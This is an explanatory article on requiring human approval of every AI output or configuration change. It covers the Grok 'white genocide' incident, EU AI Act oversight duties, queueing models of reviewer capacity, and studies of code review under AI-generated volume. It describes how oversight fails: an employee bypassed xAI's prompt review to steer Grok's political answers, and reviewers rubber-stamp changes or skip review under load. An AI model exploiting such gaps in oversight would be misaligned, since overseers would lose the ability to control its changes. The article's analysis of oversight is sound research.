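# Human approval of every AI output and configuration change: review capacity and reviewer competence

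## What does it mean for a human to approve every AI output or change?

Under per-change approval, no output, action or change of an AI system takes effect until a person has approved it. Organisations use such rules to keep somebody answerable for what an AI system does, and often adopt them after something has gone wrong, as xAI did in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok, which replies to users' posts on the social network X, had begun bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which the company said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator gives a language model before any user's message. The new text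 directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI mentioned no other change, so by its account editing one text was enough to alter the replies of a public system.

The company promised more checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and said it was setting up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems miss.

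xAI already had a review process for prompt changes when it promised review, and it admitted that someone had bypassed that process. VentureBeat noted that the company gave no names and no technical detail about how. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier episode, in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and President Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed that episode on an employee's unapproved prompt change. The May incident is poor evidence about how good reviewers are, since apparently no reviewer saw the edit. xAI lacked a way to block unapproved changes, and an approval rule that an employee can bypass protects mainly against honest mistakes.

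Less than two months after the promise, Grok posted responses containing Nazi references. Grok's team traced the behaviour to a 7 July update to an "upstream code path", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A rule requiring review of prompt edits might not have covered that update, which is a reason to state exactly which changes a rule covers.

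### What people review, and who does it

An *output* is something the system has produced for people to use, such as a letter, a diagnosis or a summary of a contract. The reviewer can see the whole output and compare it with what it should be.

An *agent's action* is a step that an AI system takes itself, such as sending an email, deleting a file or running a command. The reviewer usually gets a permission prompt, which is a request from the agent to allow one action, and has to picture what the action will do.

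A *code change* alters the program. Programmers submit it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before it is added to the main version. The changes may come from a person or from a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself to complete a programming task.

A *configuration change*, such as the May edit to Grok, alters how an AI system is set up without changing its program code. It can affect the system prompt, the model version, the system's tools and permissions, its data sources or its filters.

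Approving configuration changes requires far less reading than approving outputs. A rule covering configuration changes would have required a reviewer to read one short text on the morning of 14 May, whereas a rule covering outputs would have required someone to read every reply Grok posted on X. But configuration changes are harder to judge. An approved letter goes only to its recipient, while an approved configuration change affects every later output until somebody reverses it, so the person approving a new system prompt has to foresee answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

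The reviewer is often the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that agents which stop to ask for approval blur the line between user and overseer. It traces what people now expect of that user to older fields. The duty to prevent unintended harm comes from aviation, and the duty to authorise consequential actions comes from autonomous weapons. Users know best what they wanted done, but they want the job finished and may know little about security.

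A colleague can review the work with fresh eyes because they didn't make it, but they must work out what it is for before judging whether it is sound, usually with other work waiting. A committee, such as a change board or an AI governance panel, can combine legal, technical and business knowledge, and tends to decide at set meetings from written submissions. One piece of work can go through all of these reviews. For example, a programmer accepts a coding agent's edits one by one, a colleague reads the resulting pull request, and a committee must then approve the release.

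### Approval beforehand and checks afterwards

Approval happens before an output or change takes effect, while monitoring and later review happen once the system is already acting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual vocabulary: a person *in* the loop approves each decision, a person *on* the loop watches the running system and intervenes in exceptions, and a person *over* the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Per-change approval puts a person in the loop for changes as well as decisions. The review of prompt changes was the only one of xAI's measures that did this. A monitoring team can act quickly, but only after Grok has posted.

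The same work calls in-the-loop control the strongest and slowest of the arrangements and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping when volume is high. Over-the-loop review can handle high volume, but harm to an individual is detected late. The work recommends layering the arrangements by stakes and keeping approval of single decisions for cases above some value or for vulnerable people. For an agent that plans and acts through a long task, it calls approval of each action impossible "by construction". That seems too strong, since developers do build agents that ask for approval as they go, but it is doubtful whether anyone can keep giving those requests real attention.

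Other writers use these terms more loosely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* uses "human in the loop" for any arrangement in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. A supplier's claim to have a human in the loop therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone approves the system's outputs or changes.

### The case for approval

The best argument for approving outputs and changes beforehand is that some harm can't be undone. If an agent wipes a database that has no backup, or sends a client's medical file to the wrong address, even a perfect log of the event won't undo the harm. The argument is much weaker when a mistake is easy to reverse, because a quick rollback gets nearly the same result without delaying every sound change. The change to Grok's prompt falls between these cases, because xAI could restore the old text but people had already read the replies.

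Approval also makes a named person accountable for each decision. If something goes wrong, that person can explain why they approved it, and being accountable gave them a reason to review it carefully. This works only if they could have refused. A reviewer with forty seconds per item and a manager who resents delays takes the blame without having had control, and an organisation can be tempted by that arrangement.

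Review also spreads knowledge of a change. A second person who has read it knows that it exists and roughly what it does, which helps when its author is on holiday or has left the company. Reviewers gain this knowledge even if they find no flaws, but not if they approve the change without reading it.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't require a person to approve everything they produce, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. High-risk systems include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and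 context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be in a position to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act names as automation bias;
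- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These are all abilities, not approval steps that each output has to pass. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a taxonomy of human roles in running AI systems, makes the point more generally. It says that an overseer is not a necessary link in the default chain of decisions and can intervene without being involved in every one. It contrasts this with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing" and most naturally reads as requiring a person inside the decision itself. A well-run monitoring arrangement under Article 14 may protect people better than a person who rubber-stamps decisions,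 which might satisfy the wording of Article 22 without providing any oversight.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the Act the same way: a human must be able to override the system, and merely having one present is not enough. It cites draft European Commission guidelines on a related question, whether a system is high-risk. Under those guidelines, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot in fact overturn the output.

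Article 14 requires item-by-item approval for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the "significant consequences for persons" of an incorrect match. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Because the rule covers only actions and decisions based on a match, a match that nobody acts on needs no confirmation. Article 14 contains no approval step for edits to a prompt or to code.

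These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. Both the amending regulation on EUR-Lex and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give these dates. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are published, and advises companies not to count on a further extension. A system already on the market before its date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that until late 2027, contracts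 will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does.

### Measuring a reviewer

An organisation that adopts per-change approval anyway needs a way to tell whether it works. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 items, 10 of which have a real flaw. The counts below are invented.

| | Reviewer stops it | Reviewer approves it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flawed items | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Sound items | 99 | 891 | 990 |
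| All items | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all items under review that are flawed or dangerous, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The *hit rate* is the share of those items that the reviewer stops, here 6 of 10, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the reviewer stops, here 99 of 990, or 10%.

This reviewer is right about 897 of 1,000 items, while one who approves everything unread is right about 990. When flaws are rare enough, scoring reviewers by their share of correct decisions ranks the one who catches nothing above the one who catches six flaws. Evaluators therefore have to report hit rate and false-alarm rate separately. Hit rate is hard to measure in ordinary work because nobody has a list of the flaws that got through.

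The base rate of flawed items also affects how often a stop is correct. Of the 105 items this reviewer stopped, 99 were fine, so about 94% of the objections were mistaken and wasted people's time. If 100 of the 1,000 items were flawed, the same reviewer, with the same two rates, would make 60 correct stops and 90 mistaken ones. Colleagues would then have much more reason to take each objection seriously, even though the reviewer had become no better.

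*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. It would move flawed items from the left column of the table to the right whenever the machine presents them as sound. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, though this figure doesn't show how often they erred. The paper interprets the result as a failure of the Act's awareness clause that the clause anticipates but cannot prevent. One small study of one diagnosis is weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is reasonable to worry that a person can know about automation bias and still have a low hit rate.

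The table assumes that the reviewer read all 1,000 items. Often nobody has the time. If *N* items arrive, a share *b* of them is flawed, reviewers properly read a share *r*, and they stop a share *h* of the flawed items they read, then

flawed items stopped = *N* × *b* × *r* × *h*.

If 1% of 1,000 items are flawed, and reviewers read half the items and catch 60% of the flawed ones they read, they stop three of the ten flawed items. This assumes that they choose what to read without regard to risk and pass the rest unread. Hiring enough people to read everything would raise the number stopped only to six, and training the existing reviewers to miss nothing they read would raise it to five. An approval rule's effectiveness therefore depends on whether reviewers can read everything and whether they find the flaws in what they read, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other. The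 two interact, because reviewers can always read more items by reading each one less carefully. If they refuse to do that and the rule lets nothing through unread, the remaining items have to wait.

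## Why does a review queue grow before the reviewers are fully occupied?

Waits get long well before reviewers run out of hours, because work arrives unevenly and reviewers can't save idle time for later. If nothing arrives between nine and ten, a reviewer can't use that hour on the four items that arrive together at ten. Three of them have to wait, and the reviewer can catch up only in the time that new arrivals leave free, which is very little for a busy reviewer.

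Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, describes a review queue using three quantities. The *arrival rate*, λ, is the average number of items that come in per hour. The *service rate*, μ, is the average number a reviewer can finish per hour when there is always something to read. *Utilisation*, ρ, is λ divided by μ. When ρ is below 1, it is also the share of review time the reviewer spends working.

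### How long an item takes

Little's law, *L* = λ*W*, relates the size of a queue to the time items spend in it. *L* is the average number of items in the system, including any that someone is reading, λ is the average rate at which items arrive, and *W* is the average time an item spends in the system. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a short proof. If we plot the number of items present over a period of length *T* that begins and ends with none, the average height of the line is *L*, so the area under it is *LT*. Each item raises the line by one for as long as it is present, so the area is also the total time the items spent in the system. If *N* items arrived, that total is *NW*. Therefore *LT* = *NW*, and since λ is *N*/*T*, dividing both sides by *T* gives *L* = λ*W*.

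The proof does not depend on the order in which reviewers take the items or how long each review takes. A team with 60 open pull requests that receives 20 a day can therefore calculate, without timing any reviews, that each stays open for about three days on average.

To predict *W* from the two rates takes stronger assumptions. Suppose that one reviewer works through one queue, and that items arrive at random, independently of one another. Review times also vary at random, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution, under which a review already in progress can be expected to take as much longer as one just begun). A new item then finds *L* items ahead of it on average. Each of those takes 1/μ hours, and so does the new item, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/μ. Replacing *L* with λ*W* and rearranging gives

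*W* = 1/(μ − λ).

A reviewer who handles 3 items an hour, or one every 20 minutes, gets these results:

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Average time in the system | Average number of items present |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 67% | 1 hour | 2 |
| 2.7 | 90% | 3.3 hours | 9 |
| 2.9 | 97% | 10 hours | 29 |

Arrivals rise by 45% from the top row to the bottom, and the time rises tenfold. The reviewer facing 2.9 items an hour is still idle for about two minutes in every hour. Those two minutes are the only time available for catching up, so three extra items take about 30 hours to clear. With 2 arrivals an hour, they take three hours.

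Clearing a queue takes longer than the reviewing itself, because most reviewers also have other work. In a survey of people who write research software, *Peer Code Review in Research Software Development* (2025) found that 84% spent at most five hours a week on code review. A reviewer with five hours a week would need two weeks to clear a queue that holds ten hours of reviewing.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue is, and that nobody withdraws an item or bypasses the review. In practice, reviewers change speed and people withdraw items and bypass reviews, so the formula is more useful as a measure of the pressure on a reviewer than as a forecast of the wait.

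### Uneven arrivals and uneven items

An approximation that usually carries the name of the mathematician John Kingman allows for other patterns of work. It gives the average wait before a review begins:

wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (*c*ₐ² + *c*ₛ²)/2 × average review time.

Here *c*ₐ is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by the average gap, and *c*ₛ is the same ratio for review times. Both equal 1 under the assumptions behind the table. *Non-Parametric Models of a Service System*, a Technion lecture, credits the formula to Allen and Cunneen. It notes that the formula becomes exact as utilisation approaches 100%, so it is most reliable for the busiest reviewers.

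At 90% utilisation and 20 minutes an item, the average wait before reading starts is three hours. If nine items in ten take 10 minutes and the tenth takes 110, the average review still takes 20 minutes, but the average wait rises to 4.9 hours because everything that arrives during a long review has to wait for it to finish. If arrivals also come in bunches, so that *c*ₐ is 2, the average wait rises to 9.4 hours, even though the reviewer's total workload is unchanged.

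AI can make review work more uneven. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a human team as a single queue. In its example, a person working unaided takes an hour per task, with little variation. With AI, the person checks a draft in half an hour, but in 15% of cases an error gets past the check and comes back later as correction work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, the paper's formula gives a longer wait before anyone starts on it, 42 minutes instead of 33. The saving in average time outweighs the unevenness only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour. The numbers are illustrative, so they show that AI can speed up the typical task and still lengthen the queue, but not how often this happens.

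### A weekly committee

A committee that meets for 90 minutes a week and spends 10 minutes on each item clears nine items a week. If twelve arrive each week, the backlog grows by three a week and reaches 36 after twelve weeks. A new item then waits about four weeks, since 36 items fill four meetings. Utilisation is 133%, so at these rates the backlog keeps growing and the wait has no stable average. Extending the meeting to two hours would stop the growth but leave the 36 items in place. With 150 minutes, the committee would clear fifteen items a week and still need another twelve weeks to catch up. This example ignores items that a real committee may decide between meetings.

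Suppose also that only one member can judge security, that she needs 30 minutes alone with each item before the meeting, and that she has three hours a week for this, enough for six items. If the committee approves nothing she hasn't assessed, it clears six items a week however long it meets, and after twelve weeks 72 are waiting. Adding three members who know about law or product design wouldn't raise that weekly number. If the committee also decides on items she hasn't assessed, it clears nine a week, and the minutes list all nine as approved even though nobody competent has checked three of them for security.

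Bartolucci and Vivo define capacity as the attention of scarce reviewers, such as senior staff or specialists, not headcount. Even the security expert's three hours may overstate what the committee can do. A process normally runs as fast as its scarcest resource allows, but according to *On the Optimal Control of Parallel Processing Networks with Resource Collaboration* (2020), it can run slower when people have to work on something together. Gurvich and Van Mieghem (2015), in *Collaboration and Multitasking in Networks*, call the cause "unavoidable bottleneck idleness". If the security expert can settle items only with the lawyer present, she loses any review hours when the lawyer is unavailable.

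### What an overloaded organisation can do

The organization can let the items wait. That is safe for a change nobody needs soon, but the queue also contains repairs, and a security fix protects no one until a reviewer approves it.

Reviewers can shorten the queue by reading less carefully, and the time saved makes this very tempting. If the reviewer facing 2.9 items an hour cuts each review from 20 minutes to 15, the service rate rises from 3 to 4 items an hour, and the average time an item spends waiting and under review drops from ten hours to 55 minutes. The extra flaws that get through are much harder to notice than the shorter wait.

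Patent examination offers some evidence that reviewers check less carefully and approve more when they have less time. Each promotion cuts the time a US patent examiner is allotted per application by roughly 10% to 15%, according to Wasserman's *Responses to Questions for the Record* to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), followed individual examiners through a series of promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were of below-average quality. Promotion may change other things about an examiner's work, so lost time might not be the whole explanation. But if promoted examiners had simply become skilled enough to need less time, the extra patents shouldn't have been worse.

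Reviewers may skip checks even when they aren't lazy or tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. A reviewer who weighs that delay against the harm of a missed error will check only drafts that look risky enough, and will set a higher threshold when the queue is congested. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common and the threshold rises from an 11% chance of an error to 33%, so the reviewer lets more suspect drafts through unread.

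Adding reviewers helps a great deal when randomness causes the delay. With 2.9 arrivals an hour, a second reviewer who takes items from the same queue cuts the average time from ten hours to about 26 minutes. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, gives the formula for several reviewers, in which the average time also rises steeply near full utilisation. With two reviewers, each is idle for about half of their review time, so a manager who judges staffing by how busy people look will want to undo the hire. *SARC* concludes that choosing which of an agent's actions need a human decision also sets the arrival rate, so whoever makes that choice needs to know how many reviewers there are.

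Hiring helps less when the workload grows steadily. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) starts from the condition that the workload, meaning the number of items multiplied by the time each needs, must stay within the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. To keep up, capacity would have to grow by the same percentage, which means hiring more people each year than the year before, and there may not be enough specialists. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is only an example. Growth can also be far more abrupt, and no office can hire and train examiners in a month. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

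One way to reduce the reviewers' load is to cap how many items each person can submit. Naito reports that the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two submissions a month in 2026. A cap like this doesn't require anyone to judge quality, but it holds back good work along with bad.

They can also combine several changes into one larger item, which saves time because part of every review takes equally long whatever the item's size. *DeputyDev* (2025), a paper about an AI code-review assistant, identifies switching between tasks as the largest source of this fixed time. If 4 of the committee's 10 minutes per change go on introductions and paperwork and 6 on the change itself, three changes presented together take 22 minutes instead of 30. A 90-minute meeting then has room for four such bundles, so the committee can review all twelve changes with two minutes to spare.

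A bundle of changes is harder to review than its parts. Members must keep three changes in mind and consider how they interact, and if they object to one, they must send back all three or spend time separating them. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises earlier studies of software that link large changes to fewer detected defects, less useful comments and longer delays. Batching may therefore raise the number of changes approved but lower the share of defects caught, and in code it may not shorten the wait.

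Finally, the organisation can exempt some items from review. Exempting just under a third of them reduces the reviewer's load from 2.9 items an hour to 2 and cuts the average time from ten hours to one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending everything to a tiring reviewer can be less safe than sending less, but the effect on safety depends on which items the organisation exempts.

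### Where the argument fails

At low volume there is hardly any queue. If the same reviewer receives one item an hour, an item spends 30 minutes in the system, including 20 minutes of review. An organisation that edits its system prompt twice a month has no capacity problem, and if its approvals are poor, it should look at its reviewers' competence.

If every review takes exactly 20 minutes but items still arrive at random, the three-hour wait at 90% utilisation falls to an hour and a half. The wait disappears only if items also arrive at even intervals. An organisation can arrange this for planned changes by scheduling appointments, but not for an agent that needs approval immediately.

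The most serious objection is that AI might speed up review as much as it speeds up production. If twice as many items arrive and each takes half as long to review, utilisation stays the same and the average time in the system halves. *DeputyDev* reports reductions in average review time of up to 29%, which would leave room for about 40% more items. However, the company was testing its own tool, and the paper attributes much of the gain to authors getting feedback at once instead of waiting for a reviewer to begin. That helps, but it doesn't mean reviewers read faster. Faster review also adds capacity only if the hit rate does not fall.

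Naito limits his argument to fields where anyone may submit, errors have serious consequences, no mechanical test can establish correctness, and people or organisations are accountable for mistakes. It doesn't cover AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the institution controls the caseload. It often doesn't cover a company's review of its own coding agents either. The company can run fewer agents, whereas a patent office can't easily turn applicants away, so the company is largely responsible if its reviewers are overloaded.

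*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes making that choice in advance. An organisation would set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The proposal's main merit is that it does not offer faster reading as an option.

### What to measure

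To know its own case, an organisation needs to record:

- how many items arrive each week, and how unevenly;
- how much human time each item takes, including later corrections, and how widely that time varies;
- how many hours a week the people competent to judge the items really have for them;
- how long items have been waiting;
- what share of deliberately planted flaws the reviewers catch.

Bartolucci and Vivo warn that the variation in human time is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on rare, long cases that may appear only well after approval. An organisation that measures human time only up to approval will miss these cases and overestimate its capacity.

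The planted flaws, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also recommends, test whether reviewers are catching problems. Waiting times can mislead, since a queue may shrink because reviewers have caught up or because they have stopped reading. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company where overall completion times for code changes rose, then recovered only because more changes bypassed substantive human review.

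## What has happened to code review as AI writes more of the code?

Programmers who use AI send their reviewers much more code, and reviewers have coped partly by taking longer over it and partly by looking at less of it. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub make this easy to study because they log when somebody opens a pull request, who comments on it, who approves it, and when it is *merged*, or added to the main version of the program. These logs are good evidence of review capacity but don't show much about competence, because an approval looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the code.

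### How much more there is to review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows one software company with several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for commercial coding tools and did not limit their use. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Nobody from the company took part in the analysis.

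The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. It is harder to tell how much of this increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using the tools, and early adopters already produced far more than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output with their own output in earlier months, then subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. If everyone had started splitting work into smaller pieces, and this raised every count by 10%, the subtraction would remove that 10%. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people start at different times. The estimate can still be wrong if developers changed other habits in the same month they started using AI.

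The main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's monthly pull requests by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. About 12% came at once, and the rest built up as developers used the tools more. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. So AI probably raised output, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of developers reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. Whatever caused the increase, each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so counting pull requests understates the extra reading.

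Most firms have seen less growth. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software companies with over 700,000 employees, using 300 million work events that the analytics platform Jellyfish recorded between 2021 and March 2026. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026), pull requests rose 23% and lines of code 30% after a company brought in coding agents. The study's design resembles the one above but compares companies instead of developers. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* reports that Chen and Stratton dated each company's adoption from direct measurements of AI use and from GitHub activity.

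The 23% and the 3.1-fold growth aren't directly comparable, because the 23% is an estimate of what agents added, while the 3.1-fold growth is a raw total that also reflects an increase in active developers. The company with the target was also unusually favourable for AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound.

### How little of it reaches users

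If reviewers and others who handle code after it is written can't keep up, an increase in code should produce a much smaller increase in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang tested this in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the week of adoption would have included many people who were already using AI privately.

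They looked at three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. A commit is a recorded bundle of related code changes. Adding the second generation brought the total effect to 140%, and adding the third brought it to 180%. The gains were much smaller further along the chain:

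| What developers produce | Level after adopting all three kinds of tool (before = 1) |
|---|---:|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits increased by 180%, but releases, which are packaged versions of a program published with their own version numbers, increased by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink to estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. Inputs with a very high elasticity are interchangeable, like two brands of petrol, while inputs with an elasticity of zero are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. At 0.25, if AI output became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a producer would shift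 the mix of the two by only about 2.5%. Code and human judgement are therefore much closer to being needed in fixed proportions than to being interchangeable.

An invented example shows how quickly the gains run out. Let *A* be the AI's output and *H* the human effort, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula for combining them is

final output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

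If *H* stays the same, doubling *A* raises final output by 21%, and no increase in *A* can raise it by more than 26%. To gain more, the organisation needs more human effort or more productive human effort.

The study doesn't measure review time, though. It infers that people are the constraint because the gains shrink at each stage, and other things could explain part of that. The largest drop in the table, from 17.3 to 3.9, is between lines of code and files changed, before a reviewer would normally see the work. Wordier code may account for some of it. Later on, people also decide what is worth building, test it and choose when to release it. A team that releases monthly will make twelve releases a year however much code it writes.

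Chen and Stratton's results support the same conclusion. Companies did not close tasks and major features significantly faster after adopting agents, and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* adds that the size and complexity of those tasks didn't change either. This rules out the possibility that companies were finishing the same number of larger projects, though output may still have risen by an amount too small to detect. Chen and Stratton also measured what happened to pull requests between submission and merging, which is more direct evidence about review.

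### Where review slowed

The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49% in the companies Chen and Stratton studied. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports a rise from 7.03 days to 10.48. By Little's law, if 23% more pull requests arrive and each stays open 49% longer, about 83% more are open at any moment. The companies moved people into reviewing, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%, but this evidently wasn't enough to keep merge times down.

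Some of the added time is spent on rework. The share of pull requests that a human reviewer sent back for changes nearly doubled, according to Infobae, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The time authors take to respond counts toward the total. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but authors would still have to make the requested changes.

Jellyfish, the data vendor, gave a more positive account of an earlier version of the study, which covered 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. It wrote in a post that pull requests were moving faster and that this matched its own data, but it too reported no significant rise in features shipped. The spread of agents since then may explain the change. Either way, the larger and later analysis deserves more weight than a vendor's summary of a preliminary one.

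Review also slowed at the company with the doubling target. The company labels pull requests it attributes to AI, and by the end of the study about 90% had the label. The researchers compared labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Labelled ones took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and received about 9% more human comments. They didn't go through more rounds of revision than the others, so the delay doesn't seem to come from authors fixing worse code. The comparisons can't fully rule out that the differences arise because developers give AI different work.

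By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The number of rounds may depend on whether developers clean up AI code before submitting it.

Reviewers attribute the delay to doing work that authors used to do. Before AI, a programmer who submitted a change had usually thought about it for longer than the reviewer would. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a survey at a large multinational software company, found that 49% of respondents met authors who couldn't explain or justify a change more often than before AI, while 26% met them less often. Reviewers then have to work out what the code is for before they can judge it. Rahman and colleagues,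 who surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, call this extra work "reviewability debt". Their respondents judged whether an AI-written pull request deserved their time by whether it was limited in scope, came with reasons and tests, and had somebody answerable for it after the merge.

### Where review thinned

At the company with the doubling target, many pull requests avoided the slow queue altogether:

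| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Roughly 11 of the original 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase. The number with a human comment rose only from about 39 to 65.

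There were also one and a half times as many reviewers by then, so the number of commented pull requests per reviewer hardly rose. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, which covered a shrinking share of the work.

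A reviewer who approves without comment may have read good code closely and found nothing to say, or an AI reviewer may already have raised the points a person would have made. But the waiting times suggest that careful review remained scarce. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026, even as the company's overall times recovered.

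These findings rest on weaker evidence than the study's comparison of developers who started using AI at different times. The company had only one review process, so the study could only describe how it changed. Another change at the company in the same months, such as a new policy on automatic approval, could account for part of the shift. The company did start sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval late in the period. That was probably a response to the extra volume, but another company with the same volume might have chosen differently.

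Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 47% said that they now more often review less thoroughly than they would like, while 19% said less often. Pressure to review faster was more frequent for 42% and less frequent for 13%. One interviewee said of colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". More than half said that reviewing drains them more than before and that they have less patience and focus for it. Most also said that their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level questions, such as whether a change solves the right problem. That is a sensible use of limited attention if something else reliably catches low-level mistakes, but it is risky for security because a serious flaw can be a single missing check.

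These answers come from volunteers. Newman and colleagues invited 28,130 people, and about 9% gave usable responses. People who are fed up with reviewing may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also had to remember how things were before AI. Still, their answers are consistent with logs from another company.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how little an approval can mean in a much smaller firm. Manji is the technical lead of a London fintech startup with three people in engineering, and studied the 786 pull requests it merged between July and October 2026. AI agents contributed to at least 657 of them. On 28 September, the firm began requiring someone other than the author to approve each change. The two engineers other than Manji then gave 259 of the recorded approvals over 28 reviewer-days, where a reviewer-day is a day on which one engineer approved at least one change.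 They gave a median of 6.5 approvals per reviewer-day while also writing code.

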